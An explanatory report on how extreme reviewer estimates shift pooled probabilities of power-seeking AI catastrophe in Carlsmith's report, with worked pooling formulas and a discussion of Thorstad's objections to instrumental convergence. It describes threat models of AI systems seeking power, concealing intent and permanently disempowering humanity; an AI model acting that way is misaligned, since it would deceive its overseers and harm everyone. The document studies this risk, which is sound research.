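# How Extreme Reviewer Estimates Move the Pooled Probability of Power-Seeking AI Catastrophe

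## What did Carlsmith's reviewers estimate, and how can their answers be pooled?

In a power-seeking AI catastrophe, artificial intelligence systems gain power in ways their makers did not intend, because something is wrong with the systems' objectives, and permanently disempower humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of such a catastrophe step by step and arrived at roughly 5% by 2070. He released the report as a draft in April 2021, and a preprint followed in 2022.

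Open Philanthropy also asked outside readers to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Twelve of them have public overall estimates, which range from 0.00002% to above 77%. A pool is a single probability computed from several people's probabilities by a fixed rule. The pool of these twelve estimates is about 1% under one common rule and about 17% under another, and a few extreme estimates cause most of the gap.

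### The report and its six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy what the system would gain by holding power over people. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe", which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so could a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of events.

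The argument has six premises. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises, so the 40% for the third premise is Carlsmith's probability that alignment is difficult if APS systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong. The last column of the table shows the running product of the probabilities.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
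|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
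| 5. Disempowerment: this scales to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the doubt is about the middle premises. For the third, Carlsmith found it hard to judge how difficult it would be to make a system safe in the circumstances it would actually face, and how often people would be tempted to deploy an unsafe one anyway. For the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, which he put at about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of all human power. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the sixth.

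He also asked readers to treat the numbers as rough. When he used low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. The product is also a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

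### The twelve answers

Open Philanthropy sought reviews from several sources, and the reviewers are not a random sample of experts. The first question in the questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, was whether the report's framing made sense. The instructions discouraged using words like "plausible" and "significant risk" in place of numbers. Reviewers could write to Carlsmith or call him while they read. They gave a probability for each premise and a rough overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises hold.

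*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the reviews whose writers agreed to publication. Carlsmith posted it on 16 December 2021, then added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in this form, so the calculations here do not include it.

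The table lists the twelve overall estimates from highest to lowest and summarizes one objection or emphasis from each review. The third column gives the log-odds, which one of the pooling rules uses. "Warning shots" are smaller failures that alert people before a large one.

| Reviewer | Overall estimate | Log-odds | One point from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | above 77% | +1.21 | Expects an incompetent response even if alignment is not all that hard |
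| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | +0.62 | Advanced systems likely soon; sees many ways to get no suitable warning shots |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | −0.85 | The report underweights the problem of many actors |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | −1.99 | Wants more on the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | −2.31 | Deployment decisions involve bias as well as rational calculation |
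| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | −3.32 | Somewhat more hopeful about avoiding high-impact failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | −3.89 | Learning how to build such systems may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team | 2% | −3.89 | Warning shots and feedback should prevent high-impact failures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | −5.29 | Correction is relatively easy in most scenarios |
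| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | −5.52 | It may be easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power |
| Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist | below 0.001% | −11.51 | Catastrophes from misaligned AI and from human misuse are correlated |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | −15.42 | Doubts that disempowerment would be permanent |

Two of the entries are bounds, which this report treats throughout as point estimates of 77% for Soares and 0.001% for Anonymous 2. This places both people closer to the rest of the group than they placed themselves. Soares, for example, thought 77% a bit too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. For Lifland, the report uses 30%, his estimate for the six-premise scenarios, although he put the probability of any AI-mediated existential catastrophe at 35 to 40%.

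The public spreadsheet of results includes Carlsmith's own estimate of 5% for reference only, since he is not counted as a reviewer. Seven of the twelve reviewers gave lower estimates and five gave higher ones. According to the spreadsheet's heading, a person's overall estimate may not equal the product of their probabilities for the six premises, so the overall estimates must be pooled directly rather than recalculated from the premises.

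### Four rules for pooling

We write $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for the probabilities that $n$ people give. We illustrate each pooling rule with the same two answers, 0.1% from the first person and 50% from the second.

The arithmetic pool is the ordinary average.

$$A = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean of the forecasters' probabilities. For the pair, this is (0.1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.05%. An outsider who would pick one of the two forecasters at random and trust that person completely should assign the same probability to catastrophe before making the pick.

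The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If there is an even number of answers, the median is the average of the two middle ones.

$$M = \frac{p_{(n/2)} + p_{(n/2+1)}}{2}$$

Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest answer. With only two people, the median is the average of their answers, so it equals the arithmetic pool, 25.05%. If a third person answered 10%, the median would drop to 10% and the arithmetic pool to about 20%.

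The geometric mean of probabilities multiplies the answers and takes the $n$-th root.

$$G = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean of 0.1% and 50% is √(0.001 × 0.5), or 2.24%. Because the answers are multiplied, dividing one of them by ten lowers the result by the same factor whether that answer falls from 10% to 1% or from 0.01% to 0.001%. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same.

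The odds pool takes the geometric mean of the reviewers' odds and converts the result back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 0.1% to odds of 1/999.

$$O = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad P = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

For the pair, $O$ is √(1/999), about 0.0316, and $P$ is 3.07%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) uses the same pair as an example and rounds the answer to 3%.

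Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%, and have no limit in either direction. Averaging people's log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives exactly the same figure as the odds pool. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats this as perhaps the most natural way to see the rule, which researchers usually call logarithmic pooling. Logarithmic and linear pooling are by far the two most studied methods, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021).

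Suppose forecasters are penalised by minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what then happened. If the event occurs, the penalties for the two people in the example are 6.91 and 0.69, an average of 3.80, while the odds pool's penalty is 3.48. If it does not occur, their average penalty is 0.35 and the pool's is 0.03. The pool's penalty is 0.32 lower than the average in both cases, and no other single forecast guarantees a larger advantage over trusting one of the two people at random. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* derives the odds pooling rule from this guarantee.

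### What the four rules give for the twelve

The figures below are the results of applying the rules to the twelve overall estimates. They are this report's calculations, not Carlsmith's or his reviewers'.

| Rule | Pair of 0.1% and 50% | The twelve reviewers | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 25.05% | 16.8% | 1 in 6 |
| Median | 25.05% | 2.75% | 1 in 36 |
| Odds pool | 3.07% | 1.28% | 1 in 78 |
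| Geometric mean of probabilities | 2.24% | 0.99% | 1 in 101 |

The twelve percentages add up to about 201.4, so their mean is 16.8%. Ranked from lowest to highest, the sixth and seventh answers are 2% and Tarsney's 3.5%, so the median is 2.75%. The log-odds in the table of reviewers add up to about −52.2, and their average of −4.35 converts back to a probability of 1.28%.

The arithmetic pool falls between Levinstein's 12% and Lifland's 30%, not close to any reviewer's estimate, and nine of the twelve estimates are below it. The odds pool also falls in a gap, between Aschenbrenner's 0.5% and the two estimates of 2%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% lies between the median and the arithmetic pool. A reader could therefore cite a standard pooling rule to describe the reviewers as either more worried than he was (the arithmetic pool) or less worried (the median).

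### Why the geometric mean of probabilities is not a consistent pool

The two geometric pools, 0.99% and 1.28%, are close, but one of them has a defect that appears when reviewers are asked for the probability that the catastrophe does not happen.

A reviewer who gives catastrophe a 30% probability gives no catastrophe 70%, and a sensible pooling rule should also produce two probabilities that add up to 100%. The geometric mean of probabilities can fail to do this, as the forum user UnexpectedValues showed with an example in a reply to the post *Aggregating forecasts*. Alice says there is an 80% chance of rain and Bob says 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities of rain is about 89.0%. Their probabilities of no rain are 20% and 1%, which have a geometric mean of about 4.5%. The two pooled probabilities add up to only 93.5%.

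The shortfall is much bigger with Carlsmith's reviewers. The geometric mean of their twelve probabilities of catastrophe is 0.99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities of no catastrophe, which range from Soares's 23% to Thorstad's 99.99998%, is 76.7%. Together these make 77.7%, which is 22.3 percentage points short of 100%. Subtracting the pooled probability of no catastrophe from 100% gives a 23.3% risk of catastrophe, higher than even the arithmetic pool. The same rule therefore gives a risk of 0.99% or 23.3%, depending on whether it is used to pool the probabilities of catastrophe or of no catastrophe.

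The repair is to rescale the two results so that they add up to 100%. Writing $G'$ for the geometric mean of the probabilities of no catastrophe:

$$P = \frac{G}{G + G'} = \frac{0.992\%}{0.992\% + 76.7\%} \approx 1.28\%$$

This is algebraically the same as the odds pool. Since $G + G'$ cannot exceed 100%, the odds pool cannot be lower than the raw geometric mean. The raw mean is still a useful comparison because people do compute it, but its value of 0.99% does not belong to a coherent set of probabilities.

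Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling* that rescaled geometric pooling works only over a specified list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and that the choice of list can change the answer. Wallace and Anonymous 1 are a useful example. Both give an overall estimate of 2%, so if the only outcomes listed are catastrophe and no catastrophe, any of the above rules that yields a coherent result will pool them at 2%. But they disagree sharply about timelines, with Wallace giving APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070 and Anonymous 1 giving 90%.

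Splitting "no catastrophe" in two, according to whether APS systems become feasible, changes the geometric pool. Wallace's probabilities are 2% for catastrophe, 90% for no such systems, and 8% for such systems without catastrophe. Anonymous 1's are 2%, 10% and 88%. The three geometric means are 2%, 30% and 26.5%, and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives a pooled chance of catastrophe of 3.4%. This is higher than the 2% both reviewers gave because they disagree about whether APS systems will become feasible. An arithmetic pool would stay at 2% however finely the outcomes were divided.

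For all twelve, the same three-way split raises the pooled figure from 1.28% to about 1.7%, if we count Anonymous 2's timelines entry of above 99% as 99%. That change is small compared with the gap between 1.28% and 16.8%. From here on, the odds pool always uses the two outcomes in the reviewers' overall question, which are that power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe by 2070 or that it does not.

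## How far does one extreme answer move each pool?

Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% lowers the odds pool from 3.4% to 1.3% and the arithmetic pool by 1.5 percentage points. Soares's estimate of 77% raises the arithmetic pool by 5.5 percentage points but the odds pool by only 0.5. Both are examples of leverage, which is how much a pooled figure changes when someone removes or alters one answer.

The pooled figures below for panels with someone missing, added or changed are, like the earlier ones, new calculations from the twelve overall estimates.

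### The leverage formulas

Suppose $n-1$ people have answered and the average of their probabilities is $m$. One more person answers $x$, which makes a panel of $n$. The new average is

$$A = \frac{(n-1)m + x}{n} = m + \frac{x-m}{n}$$

so the newcomer moves the arithmetic pool by $(x-m)/n$, the distance between the new answer and the average of the others, divided by the size of the panel. The eleven reviewers other than Soares average 11.3%. His 77% is 65.7 percentage points higher, and a twelfth of that is 5.5 points, which brings the pool to 16.8%.

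The odds pool averages log-odds, so the same formula holds with log-odds in place of probabilities. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of the new answer and $\lambda$ is the average log-odds of the others, the average moves by $(\ell-\lambda)/n$. Adding an amount to log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so

$$\text{new pooled odds} = \text{old pooled odds} \times e^{(\ell-\lambda)/n}$$

Including Thorstad's estimate lowers the pooled probability from 3.4% to 1.28%. Thorstad's $\ell$ is −15.42 and the other eleven average −3.34, a gap of −12.08. Adding Thorstad shifts the average by a twelfth of that gap, or −1.007, which multiplies the pooled odds by $e^{-1.007} = 0.365$. The odds fall from 0.0354 to 0.0129.

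Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one member of a panel of twelve can move the arithmetic pool by at most 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points, by switching from 0% to 100%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one sufficiently extreme answer can push the odds pool arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%.

The next table keeps the other eleven answers fixed and varies the one in Thorstad's place.

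| Answer in Thorstad's place | Arithmetic pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25.0% | 6.42% |
| 50% | 21.0% | 4.47% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 3.75% |
| 1% | 16.9% | 3.09% |
| 0.1% | 16.8% | 2.56% |
| 0.001% | 16.8% | 1.76% |
| 0.00002% (his answer) | 16.8% | 1.28% |
| 0.0000001% (one in a billion) | 16.8% | 0.82% |
| exactly 0 | 16.8% | 0 |

Once an answer is below about 0.1%, lowering it further barely changes the arithmetic pool, but the odds pool keeps falling. Each tenfold reduction in a small answer divides the pooled odds by $10^{1/12}$, or about 1.21, a fall of 17.5%.

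A single answer can therefore have unlimited influence on the odds pool, but the pool moves slowly as the answer becomes more extreme. To lower the pool to 0.1% alone, Thorstad would have needed to give an answer of about one in $10^{20}$.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* shows how badly a logarithmic pool can do when nothing limits the effect of one extreme answer. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of $e^{-T}$, another gives it 50%, and the event happens. With equal weights, the pooled probability is roughly $e^{-T/2}$. Under the logarithmic penalty, the pool loses about $T/2$, which has no upper limit as $T$ grows, while the second expert loses only 0.69. One confident and mistaken expert can therefore make the pool's loss arbitrarily large unless some assumption about the experts rules this out. The paper goes on to assume that every expert is calibrated, meaning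 for instance that the events an expert calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time.

### Removing the reviewers one at a time

The table below shows each pool after removing one reviewer's answer, the two lowest answers, or the two highest. Trimming, which drops answers from both ends at once, is a separate matter.

| Who leaves | Answer | Arithmetic pool | Odds pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
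| Nobody | | 16.8% | 1.28% | 2.75% |
| Soares | 77% | 11.3% | 0.77% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 12.4% | 0.82% | 2% |
| Lifland | 30% | 15.6% | 0.93% | 2% |
| Levinstein | 12% | 17.2% | 1.03% | 2% |
| Nanda | 9% | 17.5% | 1.06% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 18.0% | 1.16% | 2% |
| Wallace or Anonymous 1 | 2% | 18.1% | 1.23% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 18.3% | 1.39% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 18.3% | 1.42% | 3.5% |
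| Anonymous 2 | 0.001% | 18.3% | 2.42% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 18.3% | 3.42% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | | 20.1% | 7.42% | 6.25% |
| Soares and Kokotajlo | | 5.9% | 0.45% | 2% |

Removing one answer $x$ from a panel of $n$ answers with average $A$ changes the average by $(A-x)/(n-1)$, so a reader can calculate any single removal without averaging the other answers again. Removing Soares's answer changes the average by (16.8 − 77)/11, a drop of 5.5 points. The same formula works for the odds pool when $A$ and $x$ are in log-odds.

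For five of the twelve reviewers, the pooling rule determines whether their answer raises or lowers the pool. Levinstein, Nanda, Tarsney, Wallace and Anonymous 1 all gave answers below the arithmetic pool and above the odds pool, so each of them lowers the first and raises the second. Even Wallace's fairly sceptical 2% raises the odds pool slightly.

The median column takes only three values when at most one reviewer is removed. Removing anyone from the upper half of the panel lowers the median to 2%, and removing anyone from the lower half raises it to 3.5%, whether that person said 0.5% or 0.00002%. Removing both of the lowest reviewers more than doubles the full-panel median, to 6.25%, because the two middle estimates are then Tarsney's 3.5% and Nanda's 9%, which are far apart.

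### The low end

Thorstad's estimate moves the odds pool more than any other reviewer's. Removing it raises the pooled probability from 1.28% to 3.42%, and removing Anonymous 2's as well raises it to 7.42%, nearly six times the original figure. The log-odds of all twelve reviewers sum to about −52.2, and these two account for −26.9 of that, slightly more than half.

Removing both Thorstad and Anonymous 2 raises the pooled odds more than the single removals suggest. Removing Anonymous 2 raises the odds by a factor of 1.9 if Thorstad stays, but by nearly 2.3 if Thorstad has already been removed. Thorstad's answer lowers the average of the others, which makes Anonymous 2's 0.001% look less unusual. Testing a pool by deleting one person at a time can therefore understate the combined effect of two extreme answers on the same side.

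The geometric mean of probabilities behaves in much the same way. It goes from 0.99% to 2.65% without Thorstad and to 5.83% without both.

Removing Thorstad raises the arithmetic pool from 16.8% to 18.3%, and removing Anonymous 2 as well raises it to 20.1%. Almost none of this increase depends on how extreme their answers are. Together they contribute about 0.001 percentage points to a sum of 201.4, so removing them barely changes the sum but divides it by ten instead of twelve. If both had answered 0.4%, as Garfinkel did, the full pool would have been 16.9% instead of 16.8%, and removing them would still have raised it to 20.1%. In a twelve-person panel, one low answer can lower the arithmetic pool by at most a twelfth of the others' average, and any answer close to zero lowers it by about that much.

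The two rules therefore also differ in how much imprecise answers affect them. Anonymous 2's 0.001% is only an upper bound. If the answer had been a hundred times lower, at one in ten million, the odds pool would be 0.87% instead of 1.28%, while the arithmetic pool would be the same to one decimal place. Soares's 77% is a lower bound, and entering him at 90% would raise the arithmetic pool by about one percentage point, to 17.9%, and the odds pool only to 1.39%. An imprecise low answer thus mainly affects the odds pool, while an imprecise high answer moves the arithmetic pool by more percentage points but changes both pools by less than a tenth of their value.

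### An answer of exactly zero

In the bottom row of the first table, the odds pool is zero because one person answered zero. Both geometric pools multiply the answers together, whether as probabilities or as odds, so a single zero makes the result zero whatever the other eleven people think. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply logarithmic pooling to hypothetical subagents inside a neural network, and they assume that no subagent gives any outcome a probability of zero.

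None of Carlsmith's reviewers answered zero. But if their answers had been rounded to one decimal place, Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's would both have become 0.0%, and both geometric pools would have been zero. The arithmetic pool would still have been 16.8%.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave an essay contest prize to a piece by Alex Bates that pooled survey answers about AI risk by the geometric mean of odds. In the comments under Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, another entrant, Ted Sanders, raised a similar worry. He objected that a single respondent at 0% would have brought the model's result to 0%, which he called "wrong on its face". Jaime Sevilla, who favours the geometric mean of odds, replied that anyone who gives a zero is not taking the question seriously and that one can safely ignore them.

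Ignoring zeros makes the calculation usable, but it oddly gives a reviewer who answers just above zero far more influence than one who answers exactly zero. If Thorstad had answered 0, he would have been left out and the odds pool would be 3.42%. If he had answered one in a billion, he would have been included and the pool would be 0.82%.

A veto is sometimes right. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start with the same probabilities for the four possible results of two coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads and gives zero to both sequences that begin with tails. The other sees the second toss land tails and gives zero to both sequences that end in heads. Only heads-then-tails is left after both vetoes, and geometric pooling correctly gives it a probability of 1. Arithmetic pooling gives it 1/3 and gives the other 2/3 to sequences that one of the two people knows to be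 false. Each zero in this example comes from an observation that rules a sequence out, but a forecaster asked about AI in 2070 can't have made such an observation.

The two geometric pools treat an answer of 100% differently. A reviewer who gave that answer would have infinite odds and would force the odds pool to 100%. In the raw geometric mean of probabilities, the same answer would only add a factor of 1 to the product, so a single reviewer can force this pool to 0% but not to 100%. Sanders gave an example with three equally likely worlds in which the chance of doom is 0%, 50% and 100%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is 0, but the odds pool has no value because the calculation multiplies zero by infinity. This agrees with Pettigrew and Weisberg's condition that a geometric pool of two people exists only if both give a positive probability to at least one of the same outcomes.

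For answers of 0.1%, 50% and 99.9%, the geometric mean of odds gives a pooled probability of 50%, because the answers are symmetric around 50%. The geometric mean of probabilities is 7.9%.

### The high end

Soares is the only reviewer above 70%, and Kokotajlo is next at 65%. Together they supply 142 of the 201.4 points in the arithmetic sum, or about 70%. Lifland supplies another 15% of the sum. The seven lowest reviewers, more than half the panel, supply about 4% combined.

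This explains how the arithmetic pool can be higher than nine of the twelve answers in it. Without Soares, the pool is 11.3%. Without both Soares and Kokotajlo, it is 5.9%, close to Carlsmith's original 5%. Lifland's 30% is half the sum of the remaining ten answers, and removing it as well would lower the pool to 3.3%.

High answers also set a minimum for the arithmetic pool. In his exchange with Sanders, Sevilla noted that one dissenter among ten experts can keep the average at or above a tenth of the dissenter's figure. On a panel of twelve, Soares's 77% guarantees a pool of at least 6.4%, even if everyone else answers zero. Adding Kokotajlo's 65% raises the minimum to 11.8%. The other ten reviewers together could therefore have lowered the arithmetic pool by only five more points.

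The limit follows from treating the arithmetic pool as a random choice of whom to trust, which Lee and colleagues call a random dictatorship. That choice has a one-in-twelve chance of selecting Soares's 77%, whatever anyone else answers.

A low answer also limits the arithmetic pool, but here the limit is too high to matter. With Thorstad near zero, the pool cannot exceed 11/12, or about 92%. High answers move the pool more than low ones because the other reviewers' average is low. It is between 11% and 18%, depending on who is left out, so the remaining reviewer's answer can be at most 18 points below it but more than 80 points above it. For an event that most of the panel thought 85% likely, low answers would move the arithmetic pool more.

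### High answers move the odds pool too

High answers drive the arithmetic pool, but the odds pool is sensitive to both low and high answers. Removing Soares's and Kokotajlo's high estimates lowers the odds pool from 1.28% to 0.45%.

This fall is tiny in percentage points compared with the arithmetic pool's 10.8, but the two falls are almost identical in proportion, since both pools end up at a little over a third of their starting value. Removing the two lowest answers multiplies the odds pool by 5.8 but the arithmetic pool by only 1.2. So the odds pool is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends, while the arithmetic pool is sensitive to high answers and hardly depends on how low the low ones are.

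The gap between the two pools comes from different people's estimates depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

| Panel | Gap in percentage points | Arithmetic pool divided by odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 15.5 | 13.1 |
| Without Soares and Kokotajlo | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

Removing the two reviewers with the highest estimates, Soares and Kokotajlo, cuts the percentage-point gap between the two pooled probabilities by nearly two thirds and leaves their ratio unchanged. Removing the two with the lowest estimates, Thorstad and Anonymous 2, does nearly the reverse. The lowest estimates therefore matter most for explaining why one rule gives 1 in 6 and the other 1 in 78. The highest matter most when multiplying the probability by the size of a loss, where each percentage point counts equally.

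An answer of 77% moves the odds pool less than an answer of 0.00002% because its log-odds are 1.2, much closer to zero than −15.4. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* notes that logarithmic pooling can be read as averaging the evidence behind each expert's forecast. On that reading, log-odds measure how much evidence it would take to get from 50% to the stated answer. An answer of 77% means odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favour, which is fewer than two doublings from even odds, while 0.00002% means odds of about 5 million to 1 against, which is about 22 doublings in the other direction.

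Thorstad's answer moves the pooled log-odds about twice as far as Soares's, even though those two numbers differ by a factor of about thirteen. An answer's effect depends on its distance from the other reviewers' average, not its distance from 50%. The others' average log-odds is −4.9 without Soares and −3.3 without Thorstad, so Soares is 6.1 units above the others and Thorstad is 12.1 below. Adding Soares's answer multiplies the pooled odds by 1.66, and adding Thorstad's divides them by 2.74.

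A reviewer in Thorstad's place would have had to answer about 99.98% to raise the pooled odds by as much as Thorstad lowered them, and the odds pool would then have been 8.8%. Nobody on the panel was close to that confident that a catastrophe would happen, but two people were at least that confident that it would not.

The same point holds for small revisions. If $P$ is the odds pool and $p_i$ is one reviewer's answer, a small change in that answer moves the pool at the rate

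$$\frac{dP}{dp_i} = \frac{1}{n} \times \frac{P(1-P)}{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The corresponding rate for the arithmetic pool is $1/n$ for every reviewer. In the odds pool, the denominator $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a one-point change moves the pool least when the reviewer's estimate is near 50%. Raising Soares's estimate by one percentage point would add 0.006 points to the odds pool and 0.083 to the arithmetic pool.

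If Thorstad had answered 0.00004% instead of 0.00002%, his odds would have doubled and the odds pool would have risen from 1.28% to 1.35%. Soares would also have had to double his odds, by moving from 77% to 87%, to have the same effect. In the arithmetic pool, Soares's change would add more than 0.8 percentage points and Thorstad's would add about two millionths of a point.

### The size of the panel

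Both leverage formulas divide by $n$, so each person has less influence when there are more people. The number of people needed to limit an extreme answer's influence depends on how extreme it is.

The table below is for a hypothetical panel with one member who answers like either Thorstad or Soares. The other members, however many there are, are assumed to have the same average as that reviewer's eleven actual colleagues.

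| Panel size | A Thorstad-like answer lowers the pooled odds by | Odds pool with that answer | A Soares-like answer raises the arithmetic pool by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63.5% | 1.28% | 5.5 points |
| 24 | 39.6% | 2.10% | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 21.5% | 2.71% | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 11.4% | 3.04% | 0.7 points |
| 115 | just under 10% | 3.09% | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 3.38% | 0.07 points |

The figure of 115 comes from requiring that $e^{-12.08/n} > 0.9$, which means that $n > 12.08/0.105$. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but by that standard Carlsmith's panel would have to be almost ten times as large before a single answer like Thorstad's had only a minor influence on the odds pool. Each further factor of ten in the answer adds about 22 people to the required panel. A panel of 59 would be large enough for an answer like Soares's to change the arithmetic pool by less than 10% of its value.

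An exact zero is the exception, because a single one makes the odds pool zero however large the panel is.

The table also assumes that the larger panel contains only one such person, which may be too few. Two of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers answered 0.001% or lower. If Open Philanthropy had found 120 reviewers, with ten at each of the present answers (twenty at 2%), the odds pool would still be 1.28% and the arithmetic pool 16.8%. Removing any one reviewer would then have little effect, but the ten at each end would together have exactly the influence that one person has now.

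## Do the extreme answers mean what their numbers say?

Each of the four most extreme answers can plausibly be read in a second way. The table shows how the pooled probabilities change when one answer changes and the other eleven stay the same. The pooled figures in this section are new calculations from the public spreadsheet.

| Change to one answer | Arithmetic pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|
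| None | 16.8% | 1.28% |
| Thorstad's third and fifth premises ten times higher, for a total of about 0.002% | 16.8% | 1.86% |
| Anonymous 2 at 0.0001% instead of 0.001% | 16.8% | 1.06% |
| Soares at 69%, the product of his answers to the six premises | 16.1% | 1.23% |
| Kokotajlo at 44%, the product of his answers to the six premises | 15.0% | 1.19% |

The two pools remain far apart under all of these readings. Even with the changes to Thorstad's, Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates combined, the arithmetic pool is 14.3% and the odds pool is 1.7%.

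### Thorstad's two very small premises

Thorstad's overall estimate of 0.000022% is the product of six probabilities: 75% for timelines, 20% for incentives, 0.1% for alignment difficulty, 30% for high-impact failures, 0.5% for disempowerment and 98% for catastrophe. Without alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the product would be 4.4%, which is 200,000 times as high.

Thorstad is a fairly ordinary sceptic on the four premises other than alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had given those two 40% each, as Carlsmith did, his overall estimate would have been 0.7%, higher than Aschenbrenner's or Garfinkel's, and the odds pool would have been 3.0%.

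Probably no one can tell 0.1% from 1% on the third premise, which depends on phrases like "much harder" and "superficially attractive". *Alignment report reviewer questions* describes some of the claims as imprecise and requests only "a loose sense" of reviewers' views. A reviewer who is nearly certain that a vague claim is false could write either number. Yet raising both of Thorstad's small premise probabilities tenfold, to 1% and 5%, increases the odds pool by almost half.

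According to the spreadsheet's summary of his review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that many kinds of agents will pursue power because it is useful for so many different goals. He also asked what counts as agentic planning and how much strategic awareness a system would need, and he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently.

Thorstad (2026) has since developed the first of these objections at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will seek power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires a still stronger claim, which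 Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Misalignment alone does not establish this. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad thinks the argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighs disempowerment. He accepts that training can produce wrong goals and describes an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he expects the range of errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments.

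Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that it understood the instruction, but weak evidence about the motives of a much more capable system. As he points out, a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by telling them.

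In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected that some mathematical theorems about power-seeking assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems, so the theorems do not show what is likely once designers use their judgment. He also described a "wise fool" problem, in which theorists imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with forms of learning too simple to capture human thought.

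These are serious objections to the arguments for the third and fourth premises, but they don't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A reader could agree with all of this and still give alignment difficulty 10%, because showing that the arguments for a claim are weak doesn't show that the claim is almost certainly false.

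Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment, the fifth premise, is conditional on misaligned systems having already sought power and caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, much of the case for thinking that AI systems would not want power has already failed. Thorstad would need another reason for such a low probability, such as his doubt that the loss of control would last. If the same doubt about power-seeking lies behind both small numbers, multiplying them counts it twice.

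### Anonymous 2's bounds

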